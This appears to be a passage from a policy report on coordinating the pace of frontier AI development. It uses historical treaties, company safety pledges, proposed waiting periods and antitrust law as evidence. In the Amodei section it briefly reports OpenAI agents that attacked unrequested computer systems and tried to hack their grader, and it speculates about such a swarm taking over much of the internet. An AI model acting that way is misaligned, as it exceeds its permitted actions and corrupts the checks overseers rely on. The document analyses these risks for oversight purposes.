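But ozone was an easier problem than most. The US Environmental Protection Agency estimated that the treaty would cost the United States about $21 billion and bring it about $3.6 trillion in benefits. If the United States had cut its CFCs alone, it would still have gained about $1.4 trillion. As the largest consumer, it therefore had good reason to act whatever other countries did. DuPont, the largest manufacturer, began to support controls in 1986 and expected to sell the substitutes.

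CFCs can also be detected in the air. In 2018, scientists reported that emissions of one banned gas, CFC-11, had been rising since about 2012. They later traced much of the increase to eastern China, and emissions soon fell again. Even with this evidence, it took about six years to expose the cheating. That was soon enough for the ozone layer, which recovers over decades, but the same delay would probably be too long in a race to build more capable AI.

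### The Baruch Plan

When the United Nations took up atomic energy in 1946, it had a more detailed design than the ozone negotiators ever had. An American group led by Dean Acheson and David Lilienthal, with Robert Oppenheimer as its best-known scientist, had proposed an international Atomic Development Authority. The authority would have owned or controlled uranium mines, enrichment plants and large reactors worldwide. Countries themselves could have done only safer work, such as medical research.

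This made breaches easy to recognise. If countries may enrich uranium for power but not for bombs, an inspector who finds an enrichment plant has to work out what it is for. Under the American design, any national enrichment plant would be a breach. The authority would also spread its plants among many countries, so a government that seized the ones on its territory would not gain too large an advantage. Other countries would have perhaps a year to respond before it had bombs.

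Bernard Baruch, a financier, presented the plan to a UN commission on 14 June 1946. He had added a demand that punishment for violators be guaranteed and that no member of the Security Council be able to veto it. The Soviet Union had few allies in the United Nations and relied on its veto. Five days later, the Soviet delegate, Andrei Gromyko, made a counterproposal.

| | American plan | Soviet proposal |
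|---|---|---|
| First step | Survey the world's uranium and set up international control | Ban the production and use of atomic weapons |
| When the United States gives up its bombs | After the control system is working | Within three months of the ban taking effect |
| Inspection | Broad access for an international authority | Left largely to each government; limited international inspection offered in 1947 |
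| Veto over punishment | Abolished | Kept |

The United States had about nine atomic bombs and the Soviet Union had none. Under Baruch's plan, the Soviet government would have had to reveal its mines and factories to a rival whose bombers might attack them. If the Americans had then found a reason to keep their bombs, the Soviet Union would have lost its secrecy and gained nothing. Under Gromyko's proposal, the Americans would have destroyed their bombs in return for a promise they could not check. Each side wanted the other to take the larger risk first. President Truman told Baruch that the United States should not throw away its gun until it was sure nobody else could arm.

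Smaller steps can sometimes solve this problem. Suppose that a completed agreement is worth 4 to each side, and that the side that goes first loses 10 if the other doesn't reciprocate. It should go first only if it is more than 71% confident that the other will reciprocate. If it can begin with a step that risks only 1, and the other side's response shows whether it will complete the deal, 20% confidence is enough. But a cheat might keep the early bargains to break the last one. Some concessions also can't be split up. For example, once a government has shown a rival where its secret factories are, it can't take the information back.

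A better sequence might not have saved the plan. Stalin had ordered an all-out effort to build a bomb in August 1945, and Soviet spies were already supplying American designs. If he preferred having a bomb to a world in which nobody had one, joint restraint was not an equilibrium and no proposal could have become a credible focal point. Some historians think the American offer was sincere, while others think Baruch's additions were bound to produce a refusal. Waqar Zaidi and Dafoe's *International Control of Powerful Technology* (2021) concludes from the episode that radical schemes can win broad support when the danger seems great enough, but that this support may be fragile or cynical.

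In December 1946, the commission approved the American plan by ten votes to none, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining. The vote had no practical effect, because the Soviet Union was the only country whose agreement the Americans badly needed. It tested its first bomb in August 1949.

### Agreeing that there should be a standard and fighting over which

Stephen Krasner, a political scientist, argued in *Global Communications and National Power* (1991) that states may be unable to agree on a common rule even when they all prefer to have one. There are often many efficient agreements, each favouring different states, and Krasner thought states usually fight over which to choose. Much writing on international institutions had instead focused on how states avoid outcomes that are bad for everyone. In his account, power resolves the conflict over which agreement to choose, while more information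 or trust does not. A strong state can decide who takes part in the talks, move first and leave the others to adapt, or use threats and rewards to change what the others want.

His examples come from communications. When countries did not need one another's cooperation, as with satellite pictures of the Earth, the technologically strong did as they liked and no strong international rules developed. Radio required cooperation, because two countries that broadcast on the same frequency interfere with each other's signals. Developing countries could therefore disrupt broadcasts if they disliked the rules, and each had a vote in the body that made them. They used both powers to win guaranteed shares of some frequencies and satellite positions, which would otherwise have gone to whoever was ready to use them first.

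A fight over standards can also end without a common standard. In the mid-1960s, European governments tried to choose one system for colour television. France and the Soviet Union backed SECAM, a French system, and most of Western Europe chose PAL, a German one. Viewers and manufacturers had to deal with incompatible sets for decades.

Krasner's argument complicates the case for focal points but doesn't refute it. If power determines the outcome, a focal point may only reflect what the stronger state wants, as the funding formula for UNRRA apparently did. But the weaker state in the opening example still preferred such a loss to continued deadlock. The argument matters most where the two sides have similar power, since neither can impose the outcome it prefers. The United States and China might both want a common test for dangerous AI and still disagree about whose laboratories should run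 it, because the side that runs the test would learn more about the other's models.

### How a weak standard can hold practice down

Negotiators who can't agree on a strong standard often settle for a weak one, hoping to improve it later. But everyone may then settle on the weak standard and never improve it. Gulati, reviewing a book by McAdams on the law's power to shape expectations, describes this danger in the case of products that become more valuable as more people use them. If a government endorses an inferior product, people may converge on it, and it can become entrenched.

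Suppose five AI developers test their models for 1, 1, 4, 6 and 8 weeks before release, and governments then announce a two-week standard. The two least careful developers now test for longer, but the other three may cut back because they can tell customers and investors that they meet the standard, and they expect their rivals to do no more. If all five converge on two weeks, the shortest test doubles in length but the average falls from four weeks to two. This reduces the risk if the danger comes mainly from the least careful developer, but increases it if each extra week of testing by any developer makes a disaster less likely.

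A weak standard can lose its influence once somebody proposes one that everyone prefers, as recommendations did in the experiment by van Huyck and colleagues. It is harder to replace if there are several stronger standards and the parties disagree about which to adopt (Krasner's problem), because the weak standard is the only one they have all already accepted.

Mutual recognition could have a similar effect. If governments accepted one another's safety certificates for AI, a developer could apply to the least demanding regulator. The European Community limited this risk by adopting common minimum requirements for health and safety and applying mutual recognition only to other national rules.

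The procedure for revising a standard also matters. The Montreal Protocol began with cuts of only 50%, which scientists soon considered too small. But it required regular reviews of the evidence, and a two-thirds majority could tighten the limits on substances the treaty already covered, even for members that had voted against. The Wassenaar Arrangement, under which 42 countries coordinate their controls on exports of weapons and dual-use technology, changes its lists only by consensus. Wasil and colleagues report that Russia has used this rule to impede updates since it invaded Ukraine, so other members have had to add controls of their own. Consensus is hard to reach even without such obstruction. If each of 42 countries independently has a 98% chance of accepting a change, the chance that all of them accept it is only 43%.

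### Which of these features AI shares

AI in 2026 looks more like atomic energy in 1946 than like CFCs in 1987 on most of the features that decided those two cases.

| | CFCs, 1987 | Atomic energy, 1946 | Frontier AI, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Does the leader gain by restraining itself alone? | Yes, greatly | No | Disputed |
| Are there substitutes? | Yes, or soon would be | None for the bomb | None close |
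| Can outsiders detect a breach? | Yes, from the air, though slowly | Only with intrusive inspection | Large data centres, yes; better algorithms, no |
| What can members withhold from outsiders? | Trade in CFCs and products containing them | Little that the Soviet Union needed | Advanced chips, cloud computing and access to models |

The last row is the most encouraging for AI. A group of countries that controlled the supply of advanced chips could refuse to sell them to countries outside an agreement, which would give most states a strong reason to join. But the threat is weakest against the states that matter most, because a country that makes its own chips and has a huge home market loses little by staying out. China has been working to become such a country.

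*International Institutions for Advanced AI* (2023) considers several possible new bodies, including a scientific commission like the panel that advises members of the Montreal Protocol, and an organisation that sets safety standards and might monitor compliance. It describes getting states to take part as one of the main difficulties, and monitoring across major geopolitical divides as likely to be very hard. A commission would be easier to create, and AI summits and UN bodies have already begun to do some of its work. It could narrow states' disagreement about how dangerous AI is, which determines which game they think they are playing, though states may also fight over who sits on it.

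Wasil and colleagues compared five agreements on dual-use technologies and found that existing bodies have considerable power to inspect but little power to enforce. Any member of the Chemical Weapons Convention can demand an inspection of another at 12 hours' notice, and the target has no right to refuse, but no member made such a demand in the convention's first 25 years. The International Atomic Energy Agency can send inspectors but must leave punishment to the Security Council. These bodies also give advanced countries extra influence. The atomic agency reserves 13 of its 35 board seats for them, which makes the agency easier for powerful states to accept but does little to reassure other states.

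Good inspection can't protect an agreement from a change of government. Under the 2015 nuclear deal, Iran limited its programme in return for relief from sanctions, and inspectors confirmed that it was complying. The United States withdrew anyway in 2018, under a new president, and Iran gradually stopped complying. In 2023, Russia suspended its participation in the New START treaty with the United States, but both countries said they would still respect the treaty's limits on warheads. Those limits remained a focal point for a time, although neither side had inspectors to check that the other was keeping to them.

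Wasil and colleagues suggest that the United States and China could borrow from the START treaties. Both parties had large arsenals, so they could accept the same limits and admit each other's inspectors on equal terms. The countries Baruch and Gromyko represented were not so evenly matched. The steps of an AI agreement might likewise be easier to order if the United States and China were nearly level, but in the model by Roussel and colleagues, nearly level countries are also the most likely to race out of fear that the other will win.

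## Pledges among AI companies

AI companies don't need a treaty to promise one another that they will slow down. Biologists made a similar promise in 1974, when they stopped some of their own experiments because they feared creating dangerous microbes.

### The recombinant DNA moratorium

By the early 1970s, biologists could join DNA from different organisms and copy it inside bacteria. In July 1974, eleven researchers led by Paul Berg of Stanford University published a letter asking colleagues worldwide to put off two kinds of experiment with this recombinant DNA. One would give bacteria new toxins or new antibiotic resistance. The other would give them genes from animal viruses, including viruses that cause cancer. The letter also called for an international meeting early the next year.

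In February 1975, about 140 people, most of them scientists, met at the Asilomar conference centre in California. They agreed on rules to replace the pause. Most experiments could go ahead with precautions that matched their risk, such as sealed cabinets or weakened bacteria that could not survive outside a laboratory. A few of the most dangerous experiments remained off limits. In 1976, the US National Institutes of Health (NIH) issued guidelines based on these recommendations and made them a condition of its grants.

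As far as anyone knows, every laboratory kept to the pause. The forbidden experiments were specific, few laboratories could do them, and most of those laboratories depended on public funders. Scientists get credit for a discovery by publishing it, so anyone who broke the pause would have had to hide the result or reveal the violation. Laboratories lost little by waiting about seven months if their rivals waited too, and everyone knew roughly when the next decision would come.

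The later rules came under more strain. In 1977, researchers at the University of California, San Francisco, who were competing to clone the insulin gene, used a DNA carrier that the NIH had not yet approved, then destroyed the material. Berg wrote in *Nature* in 2008 that most researchers in the 1970s had worked for public institutions and could speak freely, whereas many now worked for companies with commercial interests to protect. Most AI developers also have such interests. They keep their best methods secret and can profit from a model without explaining how they trained it.

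### From the pause letter to the Seoul commitments

The March 2023 letter asking AI laboratories to pause for six months met none of the four conditions for credibility well. Elon Musk signed it the same month he incorporated a new AI company, xAI. In April, Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said the company was not training GPT-5 and would not do so for some time. OpenAI was therefore already doing part of what the letter asked, but on its own schedule, and its rivals could not tell from this how long it would wait.

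Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, raises a different objection in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), arguing that a pause made little sense in 2023 because nobody could have used the time well. Models then were too weak to deceive people or act coherently on their own, so studying them would have revealed little about the dangers of later ones. The biologists at Asilomar, by contrast, had a definite task, matching precautions to experiments they already knew how to do.

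A pause can also start when somebody finds a danger instead of on a fixed date. *Coordinated Pausing* (2023) sets out a scheme of this kind in five steps:

1. Developers test their most advanced models for dangerous capabilities.
2. A developer whose model fails the tests pauses certain research and development.
3. The other developers learn of the failure and pause related work too.
4. Researchers analyse the dangerous capability and put precautions in place.
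5. Work resumes once the models meet agreed safety thresholds.

The third step keeps a developer from falling behind because it reported a danger. Otherwise, developers would have a reason not to search thoroughly for dangers. But rivals may suspect that a company near the front has declared a danger just to slow them down. In one of the four versions the paper considers, a single auditor would test every company's models, which would reduce both problems.

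Sixteen companies, including OpenAI, Google, Meta, xAI and the Chinese company Zhipu, signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments at a summit in Seoul in May 2024, and four more joined later. Each promised to publish a safety policy by the next summit, in Paris in February 2025, setting out what level of risk it would consider intolerable and how it would stay below that level. Each also promised not to develop or deploy a model if it could not do so.

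METR, a non-profit organisation that evaluates AI models, counted twelve companies with such policies in 2025, so about 40% of the signatories had missed the deadline with no penalty. xAI published a draft on time and promised a final version within three months, but took about six. Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro in March 2025 but didn't publish a safety report until weeks later. Sixty British politicians accused Google of breaking the Seoul commitments, which it denied. The commitments don't say how soon a report must follow a release, so there was no way to settle the argument.

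The Seoul commitments made it normal for a leading developer to have a safety policy. But each company chose its own risk thresholds, so a company could keep its promise while tolerating more danger than the others.

### Safety policies that companies can rewrite

Anthropic published the first of these policies, its Responsible Scaling Policy, in September 2023. It defined AI Safety Levels, modelled on the biosafety levels that laboratories use for dangerous microbes. Those biosafety levels grew partly out of the rules that followed Asilomar. Anthropic committed to pausing training if a model became capable enough to need the next level's safeguards before they were ready. OpenAI published its Preparedness Framework in December 2023, and Google DeepMind published its Frontier Safety Framework in May 2024.

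Anthropic's policy has a mixed record. In May 2025, the company narrowed its security standard so that it no longer had to protect against some sophisticated insiders. Shortly afterward, in the same month, it exceeded its policy by applying stricter safeguards to Claude Opus 4 as a precaution, although it had not established that the model needed them.

In February 2026, Anthropic dropped its promise to pause development on its own. The new version of its policy separates what Anthropic will do regardless of its rivals from what it thinks the whole industry should do. The company said it would still consider delaying development if it was leading the race and thought the risk of catastrophe was significant. Jared Kaplan, its chief science officer, told *Time* that stopping would not help anyone if competitors kept going. Since April 2025, OpenAI's policy has allowed the company to relax some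 requirements if a rival releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards.

The two-company example would lead us to expect these changes. A company that promises restraint whatever its rivals do gets the worst payoff if they race, so it has good reason to withdraw the promise once it doubts that they will hold back. The revised policy is more honest about this. But a rival reading it in 2026 could no longer count on Anthropic to stop at a known point, and Anthropic's list of what everyone should do bound nobody, because the other companies had not signed it.

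### A statement from the employees

In July 2026, employees of the leading companies published *Pacing the Frontier*, a short statement about AI that can do AI research. They warned that AI might start to improve faster than people could understand or control it, and that each company and country faced intense pressure not to slow down alone. They asked the US government to support an international effort to build the tools needed to "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development". Pacing here means limiting how fast AI capabilities advance, without halting development.

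John Schulman, chief scientist of the AI company Thinking Machines, wrote that he signed because the statement "helps establish common knowledge" that coordination might be necessary. Many employees of AI companies probably already worried about the speed of progress and suspected that people at rival companies did too. After July, they could all see that the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta and the chief executive of Anthropic had signed the same statement.

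Mowshowitz (2026), in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace the Frontier*, reproduces a count of the early signatures by Andrew Trask, who estimated the size of each workforce from LinkedIn:

| Company | Signatures | Employees | Share who signed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 546 | 5,567 | 9.8% |
| OpenAI | 350 | 10,473 | 3.3% |
| Google and Google DeepMind | 199 | 10,219 | 1.9% |

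The share was much higher among senior researchers, and many people at Meta also signed. Mowshowitz found xAI conspicuously missing, which matters because one company that nobody expects to hold back can discourage the others from doing so.

OpenAI and Anthropic both endorsed the statement. OpenAI said it expected the world to need to pace AI "at some point in the future" and hoped to contribute to government-led work. Neither company gave anything up by endorsing the statement or used its endorsement to tell rivals what it would do next.

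The statement's wording made it easy to sign. It called for preparation rather than an immediate slowdown, and it avoided saying how bad the danger was. Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute complained that the phrase "address emerging risks" could refer either to today's security failures or to the end of humanity. Mowshowitz agreed that the phrase was as ambiguous as possible, but thought this was right because fewer people would have signed a blunter text. Such ambiguity is reasonable in a statement meant to show broad concern, but it would be a serious flaw in an agreement to slow down, because the parties have to know what they have agreed to.

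### Amodei's three steps

Amodei went further in September, writing that AI had been advancing drastically faster since about the summer because it was increasingly helping to build its successors, a process called recursive self-improvement. He was also alarmed by an incident in which a swarm of OpenAI's agents attacked computer systems nobody had asked them to attack and tried to hack the program grading them. He thought a more capable swarm with the same tendencies could take over much of the internet within six to twelve months.

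He proposed three steps, which companies and governments need not take strictly in order:

| Step | Who has to act | Status when he proposed it |
|---|---|---|
| Give outside evaluators ongoing access to each company | Each company alone | Anthropic committed to it at once |
| Agree on common safety standards and limits on the rate of progress | Companies in democratic countries together | Needs government support, partly for legal reasons |
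| Coordinate with authoritarian governments | The United States and other democracies | Depends on whether each side can verify what the other does |

The least demanding step comes first and makes the others easier to check, much like the small steps that might have helped the Baruch Plan. Amodei believed that an extra year or two before AI reached critical capabilities could greatly reduce the danger if companies spent it on alignment, which means making AI systems do what their developers intend.

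*Embedded evaluators* work inside a company but don't answer to its managers. An evaluator team, for example from METR, would have roughly the same access as an employee. It would check the company's training practices against its promises, examine the training process as well as the finished model, and report incidents. Amodei compares the evaluators to the government supervisors who sometimes work inside banks.

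Suppose that outsiders have a 15% chance of noticing that a company has broken a pacing agreement, and that an embedded team raises this to 60%. With the payoffs used earlier for compliance (4) and detected cheating (2), a 15% chance of detection deters a company only if undetected cheating would earn it less than about 4.4. A 60% chance raises that limit to 7. This is a big improvement, but it would still not deter a company that expects a secret lead to win it the whole market.

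The comparison with banking also offers limited reassurance. Bank supervisors have legal powers, while a company that invites evaluators in can ask them to leave. Even so, dozens of government examiners working at JPMorgan Chase missed the dangers of trades that lost the bank about $6 billion in 2012. Evaluators can reassure a company's rivals only if the rivals learn the evaluators' findings, so the companies must also decide how much of each report to release.

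### The White House Accord

On 29 September 2026, President Trump and executives of six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, "super intelligence" being the president's preferred name for AI in general. The six were Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI (by then part of SpaceX) and the chipmaker Nvidia. Free Press Journal's *US President Donald Trump, Tech Giants Sign 'Morally Binding' Frontier AI Safety* (2026) quotes the text, which asks each company for four layers of control:

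1. Internal controls that monitor a model's capabilities and alignment during training and deployment, including its potential for cyberattacks and for biological and chemical threats. The controls should also keep models from hacking other systems in unintended ways.
2. An internal team that makes sure these controls are "operating as intended" and that the company fixes any problems.
3. An "independent external auditor or evaluator" who assesses the same thing from outside.
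4. An independent committee of the board of directors that receives reports from all of them.

The companies also agreed to meet regularly to set standards and accepted that turning the measures into law might eventually make sense, as Mascellino (2026) reported in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*. The accord creates no legal duties. Trump called it morally binding and, according to CBS News' *Trump and major AI executives sign "morally binding" voluntary controls* (2026), "almost like a constitution".

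So Amodei's rivals accepted a weaker form of his first step within weeks. Under the accord, auditors check whether a company's controls work as intended, which means they can approve weak controls that work as designed. Amodei wanted embedded evaluators to judge whether the controls were adequate as well. The accord also doesn't mention employee-like access, and auditors report their findings to the company's own board, so companies learn little about their competitors from the audits.

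The main purpose of his second step was to limit the rate of progress, but the rivals did not accept any such limit. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summed up the terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves."

The government then put some pressure behind the accord. Its AI task force, the Super Intelligence Force, told companies in October to report incidents, as Stan (2026) described in *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*. On 3 December, the task force and the six companies agreed on dates, which appear in Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'*:

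| Deadline | What each company agreed to do |
|---|---|
| End of December 2026 | Set up its own safety-monitoring team, engage an outside auditor, and publish a plan and timetable for technical safety controls |
| End of January 2027 | Adopt minimum standards for those controls, and try to convene independent board members to check that it is complying |

The accord's two deadlines make it easier to check than the Seoul commitments were, because hiring an auditor is public and unambiguous. Meeting them also demands little of a company, so it has little reason to cheat. But the accord sets no deadline for the auditors to finish their work, and a company that wanted to look careful while racing its competitors could meet both deadlines.

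### A six-week delay

On 30 November, Amodei announced that Anthropic had already postponed the pretraining of its next model from November to January. Pretraining is the long initial stage in which a model learns from huge amounts of data. The company wanted the time to protect the model from theft and improve its alignment. No security incident had prompted the delay. Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*, adds that Anthropic would wait longer if necessary, and that the announcement came less than two weeks after the company's shares began trading.

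In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), Amodei also reported that Anthropic had begun working with embedded evaluators. The company had paused the launch of new frontier models while it improved its safeguards against misuse. As an experiment, it would wait 14 days after training each model that advanced the frontier before using that model for research on making later models more capable.

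Amodei called a six-week delay very substantial in a race where the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, thinks the effect is tiny. *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (Lifland, 2026) reports that in the group's model, the delay pushes back dangerous capabilities by a median of two to three days, though Lifland thinks this is a slight underestimate.

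The main reason is that Anthropic postponed one training run without stopping its other research. Its staff and existing models can keep finding better methods to use in the postponed run. If a 42-day delay sets the company back by two and a half days, it still makes about 94% of its normal progress during the delay. The estimate comes from a model with many uncertain assumptions, but it illustrates a general weakness in pledges that cover a single activity. Navies in the 1920s kept to the limit on battleships and built cruisers instead, and an AI company that delays pretraining can similarly move its people and chips to other work.

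Anthropic's stated purpose for the delay was to have better security in place before it had a more dangerous model to protect. Six weeks of security work may be valuable for that purpose even if the delay slows capabilities only slightly.

Outsiders can't easily tell how much Anthropic gave up by delaying. When StanislavKrym (2026) posted the news in *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks*, one commenter asked whether Anthropic had simply finished a round of pretraining and was now using its computing power for the later stages, as it would have done anyway. If so, the delay would be a poor signal, because an insincere company could have announced it without giving anything up. Another commenter replied that an employee would probably expose such a trick. Embedded evaluators could help settle the question, and a publicly traded company also risks lawsuits if it misleads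 shareholders about something important.

Amodei argues that, despite the danger, a halt is neither feasible nor desirable, because AI will bring great benefits and authoritarian states must not build it first. A commenter on StanislavKrym's post gave the underlying calculation. Suppose Anthropic believes there is an 80% chance that things will go well if it builds powerful AI quickly, and a 60% chance if anyone else does. It would then expect stopping alone to make the outcome worse. But every company can reason this way. At most one of them can be the safest, but if each believes it is, they will all keep going.

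Anthropic's answer to this difficulty is what Amodei calls a "race to the top", in which a company shows that a careful practice is possible and market pressure makes others copy it. He asks new recruits to tell the companies they turned down which safety practice attracted them to Anthropic, and says those companies almost always become more interested in that practice. But he admits that this works best for a company in the lead, and that being in the lead speeds up the field. In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Mowshowitz (2026) objects that Anthropic therefore encourages its rivals to race towards superintelligence as well as towards better practices, which is not worthwhile if those practices are still inadequate. Recruitment is also better suited to spreading practices that require little sacrifice, because a company might hire an evaluator to please applicants but would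 hardly give up six months of progress for them.

### How a speed limit would work

Amodei wants the government to make waiting periods compulsory. He would start at 60 to 90 days and let a qualified agency lengthen the wait. The rule would work as follows:

1. A company finishes training a model that is significantly more capable than its predecessors.
2. The waiting period begins. The company may not use the model to make future frontier models more capable, though its researchers can still use older ones.
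3. The company and its evaluators study the new model in the meantime.
4. When the period ends, the company may use the model for research on its successor, unless the agency has extended the wait.

The aim is to prevent a chain in which each model builds the next and people have no time to understand any of them. A waiting period has more effect as development gets faster. The figures below are illustrative and assume that work on the next model cannot begin until the wait is over.

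| Time needed to build the next model | Total with a 14-day wait | Total with a 90-day wait |
|---|---|---|
| 120 days | 134 days (12% longer) | 210 days (75% longer) |
| 60 days | 74 days (23% longer) | 150 days (2.5 times as long) |
| 30 days | 44 days (47% longer) | 120 days (4 times as long) |

In practice, people and older models would keep working during the wait, so the slowdown would be smaller. Lifland estimates that a wait of 60 to 90 days, starting in January 2027, would delay AI that fully automates AI research by about two months, and AI that can do nearly all white-collar work by three and a half to five months. A 14-day wait throughout the same period would delay these milestones by about two weeks and four weeks, respectively. Even the short wait would matter more than postponing one training run, because it would apply to every new model.

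These estimates generously assume that the wait applies to every small improvement. A rule that covered only "significantly" better models would encourage companies to advance in many steps, each too small to count. Evaluators would also have to distinguish research that makes models more capable from research that makes them safer, although a new model might write code for both.

Lifland welcomes waiting periods but prefers a cap on the computing power that companies use for AI research and development. Amodei puts more weight on letting the government block training or deployment when a model presents an unacceptable risk. A cap gives everyone a number to follow, but it has the same weaknesses as other computing thresholds. Blocking depends on judgments about each model that companies would find hard to predict and easy to dispute.

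### The antitrust obstacle

Competition law makes it risky for companies to agree on any of this among themselves. The Sherman Act of 1890 forbids agreements between competitors that unreasonably restrain trade, and courts are especially suspicious of deals to limit output. If OpenAI, Google and Anthropic agreed to release fewer or weaker models for a year, their customers could argue that this was such a deal. Geoff Penington, an OpenAI employee who signed the July statement, named antitrust among the difficulties of coordinating a slowdown.

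Good intentions are not a reliable defence under antitrust law. In 1978, the Supreme Court struck down a rule that stopped engineers from bidding against one another on price, rejecting their argument that price competition would lead to unsafe buildings. Antitrust enforcers also have good reason to distrust companies that agree to hold technology back. In 1969, the Justice Department accused the largest American carmakers of conspiring to delay devices that would reduce pollution. The carmakers settled without admitting guilt.

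The law allows a company to slow down on its own, as Anthropic did, and generally allows companies to share information about dangers or ask the government to regulate them. They can also seek the Justice Department's opinion of a plan before they carry it out. But they can't safely promise one another to slow down if the others do. Amodei wrote in September that some of the most effective forms of coordination were "legally challenging" for this reason.

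Governments can remove the antitrust obstacle by imposing the same limit on every company, which would make a private agreement unnecessary. Congress could also exempt pacing agreements from antitrust law. The Defense Production Act already gives companies a defence against antitrust claims when they carry out certain government-sponsored voluntary agreements. The accord's regular meetings could become a place to work out such an agreement, but the accord itself grants no exemption.

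### Who would benefit from slowing down?

Critics suspect that leading companies want rules that would keep others from catching up. Auditors and evaluators are a greater burden on a small company's budget than on a giant's, and a limit on everyone's pace would tend to keep the current leaders ahead. Amodei acknowledges that people accuse Anthropic of trying to capture its regulators. His September essay lends the critics some support, since he recommends coordinated pacing partly because developers could do safety work "without sacrificing commercial advantage".

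That advantage also makes a pacing agreement possible, because a leader that expected to lose its position would not sign. Laggards have less reason to sign. In the earlier example where the leader got 70% of the prize, the perceived risk of disaster needed to make restraint worthwhile was nearly three times as high for the follower as for the leader. A company such as xAI, which was behind in 2026, could reasonably object to helping its competitors stay ahead.

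Some of Amodei's proposals would be expensive for Anthropic. He opposes any law under which complying with safety rules would be enough to protect a company from lawsuits, and he wants states to remain free to pass stricter laws. A company that only wanted protection from competition would be more likely to ask for a single weak federal law and immunity from lawsuits. The charge of seeking protection from competition is stronger against arrangements in which the leading companies write their own standards in private, as the accord allows.

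The other common reason for not slowing down is competition with China. Amodei estimates that American models rarely lead Chinese ones by more than 6 to 12 months. Losing a full six weeks would use up between an eighth and a quarter of that lead. But if the AI Futures Project is right that the delay sets progress back by two or three days, it would use up less than 2%. Anyone who considers the delay trivial therefore can't consistently argue that it would let China win the race.

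A longer slowdown might shrink the American lead less than expected, because Chinese progress depends partly on American progress. AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* points out that if American companies had weaker models, Chinese companies would gain less from distillation, which means training a model to imitate a better model's answers. There would also be fewer valuable models and methods to steal. Mowshowitz adds that the United States has other ways to slow China, such as tighter controls on chips.

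These replies support delays of months. Lifland thinks making the risk very small would take many years, far longer than any American lead, so companies could not do it without an agreement between governments. He would pause AI research and development as soon as possible, partly to convince China that the United States was serious, and then try to negotiate. If that failed, he would resume as slowly as the competition allowed. Amodei thinks careful companies can make the risk very small, and his November essay gives international agreement a smaller role. They disagree mostly about how hard alignment is. A lead of several months and some government help might provide nearly enough time if the work takes a year or two, but if it takes a decade, pledges among American companies can only give diplomacy more time.

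### What each company had done by December 2026

All six signatories of the accord had published a safety policy and agreed to the December and January deadlines, none of which had arrived by 6 December. Their other actions differed widely.

| Company | First safety policy | Other steps in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 2023 | Endorsed the July statement, brought in embedded evaluators, paused model launches, postponed pretraining and adopted a 14-day wait |
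| OpenAI | 2023 | Endorsed the July statement, disclosed testing incidents and, by Altman's account, partly halted work to deal with misalignment |
| Google | 2024 | Senior employees signed the July statement |
| Meta | 2025 | Senior employees signed the July statement; the company disclosed a testing incident |
| xAI | 2025 | Few visible steps beyond the accord |
| Nvidia | 2025 | Few visible steps beyond the accord |

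OpenAI's halt, which Mowshowitz mentions in passing, seems to have been a response to its own models' behaviour rather than part of a plan to pace the industry. Anthropic had done the most to slow itself down, but remained free to change its mind. In February it had abandoned its rule about when to pause, and in November it chose to delay, so its competitors learned that it was willing to wait but not when it would do so again. None of the six companies had promised the others that it would slow down by a stated amount if they did the same.

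## Competing international forums and the talks between the United States and China

Pledges among American companies can give governments more time for diplomacy, but by December 2026 they had not agreed on where to conduct it. Governments could negotiate AI rules through a series of summits, the United Nations, a network of national testing institutes, an organisation China had proposed, or direct talks between the United States and China.

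Choosing a forum is itself a coordination problem. A government has reason to bring its serious offers to a forum if it expects the others to do the same. If it expects them to treat the forum as a formality, it will send junior officials and save its concessions for elsewhere.

### Who signed and who refused

The British government held the first AI summit in November 2023 at Bletchley Park. Twenty-eight countries and the European Union signed a declaration that the most capable AI models could cause "serious, even catastrophic, harm". The United States and China both signed, and they have seldom signed the same AI declaration since.

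| Forum | What it offers | United States | China |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bletchley Park summit, November 2023 | A declaration on the dangers of frontier AI | Signed | Signed |
| Seoul summit, May 2024 | A promise by ministers to work out shared thresholds for severe risks | Signed | Took part but did not sign |
| Paris summit, February 2025 | A statement on "inclusive and sustainable" AI | Refused | Signed |
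| New Delhi summit, February 2026 | A declaration of voluntary aims | Signed | Signed |
| International AI Safety Report | A regular review of the scientific evidence | Backed the 2025 edition but not the 2026 one | Nominated an expert |
| Network of AI safety institutes | Joint tests of AI models | Member | Not a member |
| UN scientific panel and Global Dialogue | A yearly report and a yearly meeting | Voted against appointing the panel | Supports both |
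| World AI Cooperation Organization | A permanent body, with headquarters planned in Shanghai | Outside | Proposed it |

The promise made in Seoul to develop shared thresholds could have mattered most, because every government would have known what the others considered too dangerous. Ministers wanted proposals ready for the Paris summit, but the French hosts widened the agenda to jobs, investment and the environment, and no thresholds emerged. In Paris, the American vice-president, JD Vance, warned against excessive regulation, and the United States refused to sign the summit's statement. Britain also refused, partly because it thought the statement didn't address national security enough. In New Delhi, more than 80 countries, including the United States and China, signed a declaration that contained no concrete commitments. The two powers have both signed a text only when it required nothing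 of either.

The subject of the summits also kept changing. The first was about safety, the third was called the AI Action Summit, and the fourth was called the AI Impact Summit. A government with a serious proposal on dangerous capabilities could not be sure that the next host would put it on the agenda.

The network of safety institutes has a narrower task. Ten members, including the United States, Britain, Japan and the European Union, first met in San Francisco in November 2024. They run the same tests on the same models and compare the results, and they have found that small differences in test setup can change a model's score. Governments will need this work if they ever make a rule depend on a test. But China is not a member, and the institutes can't make a developer do anything. The American and British institutes both dropped the word "safety" from their names in 2025.

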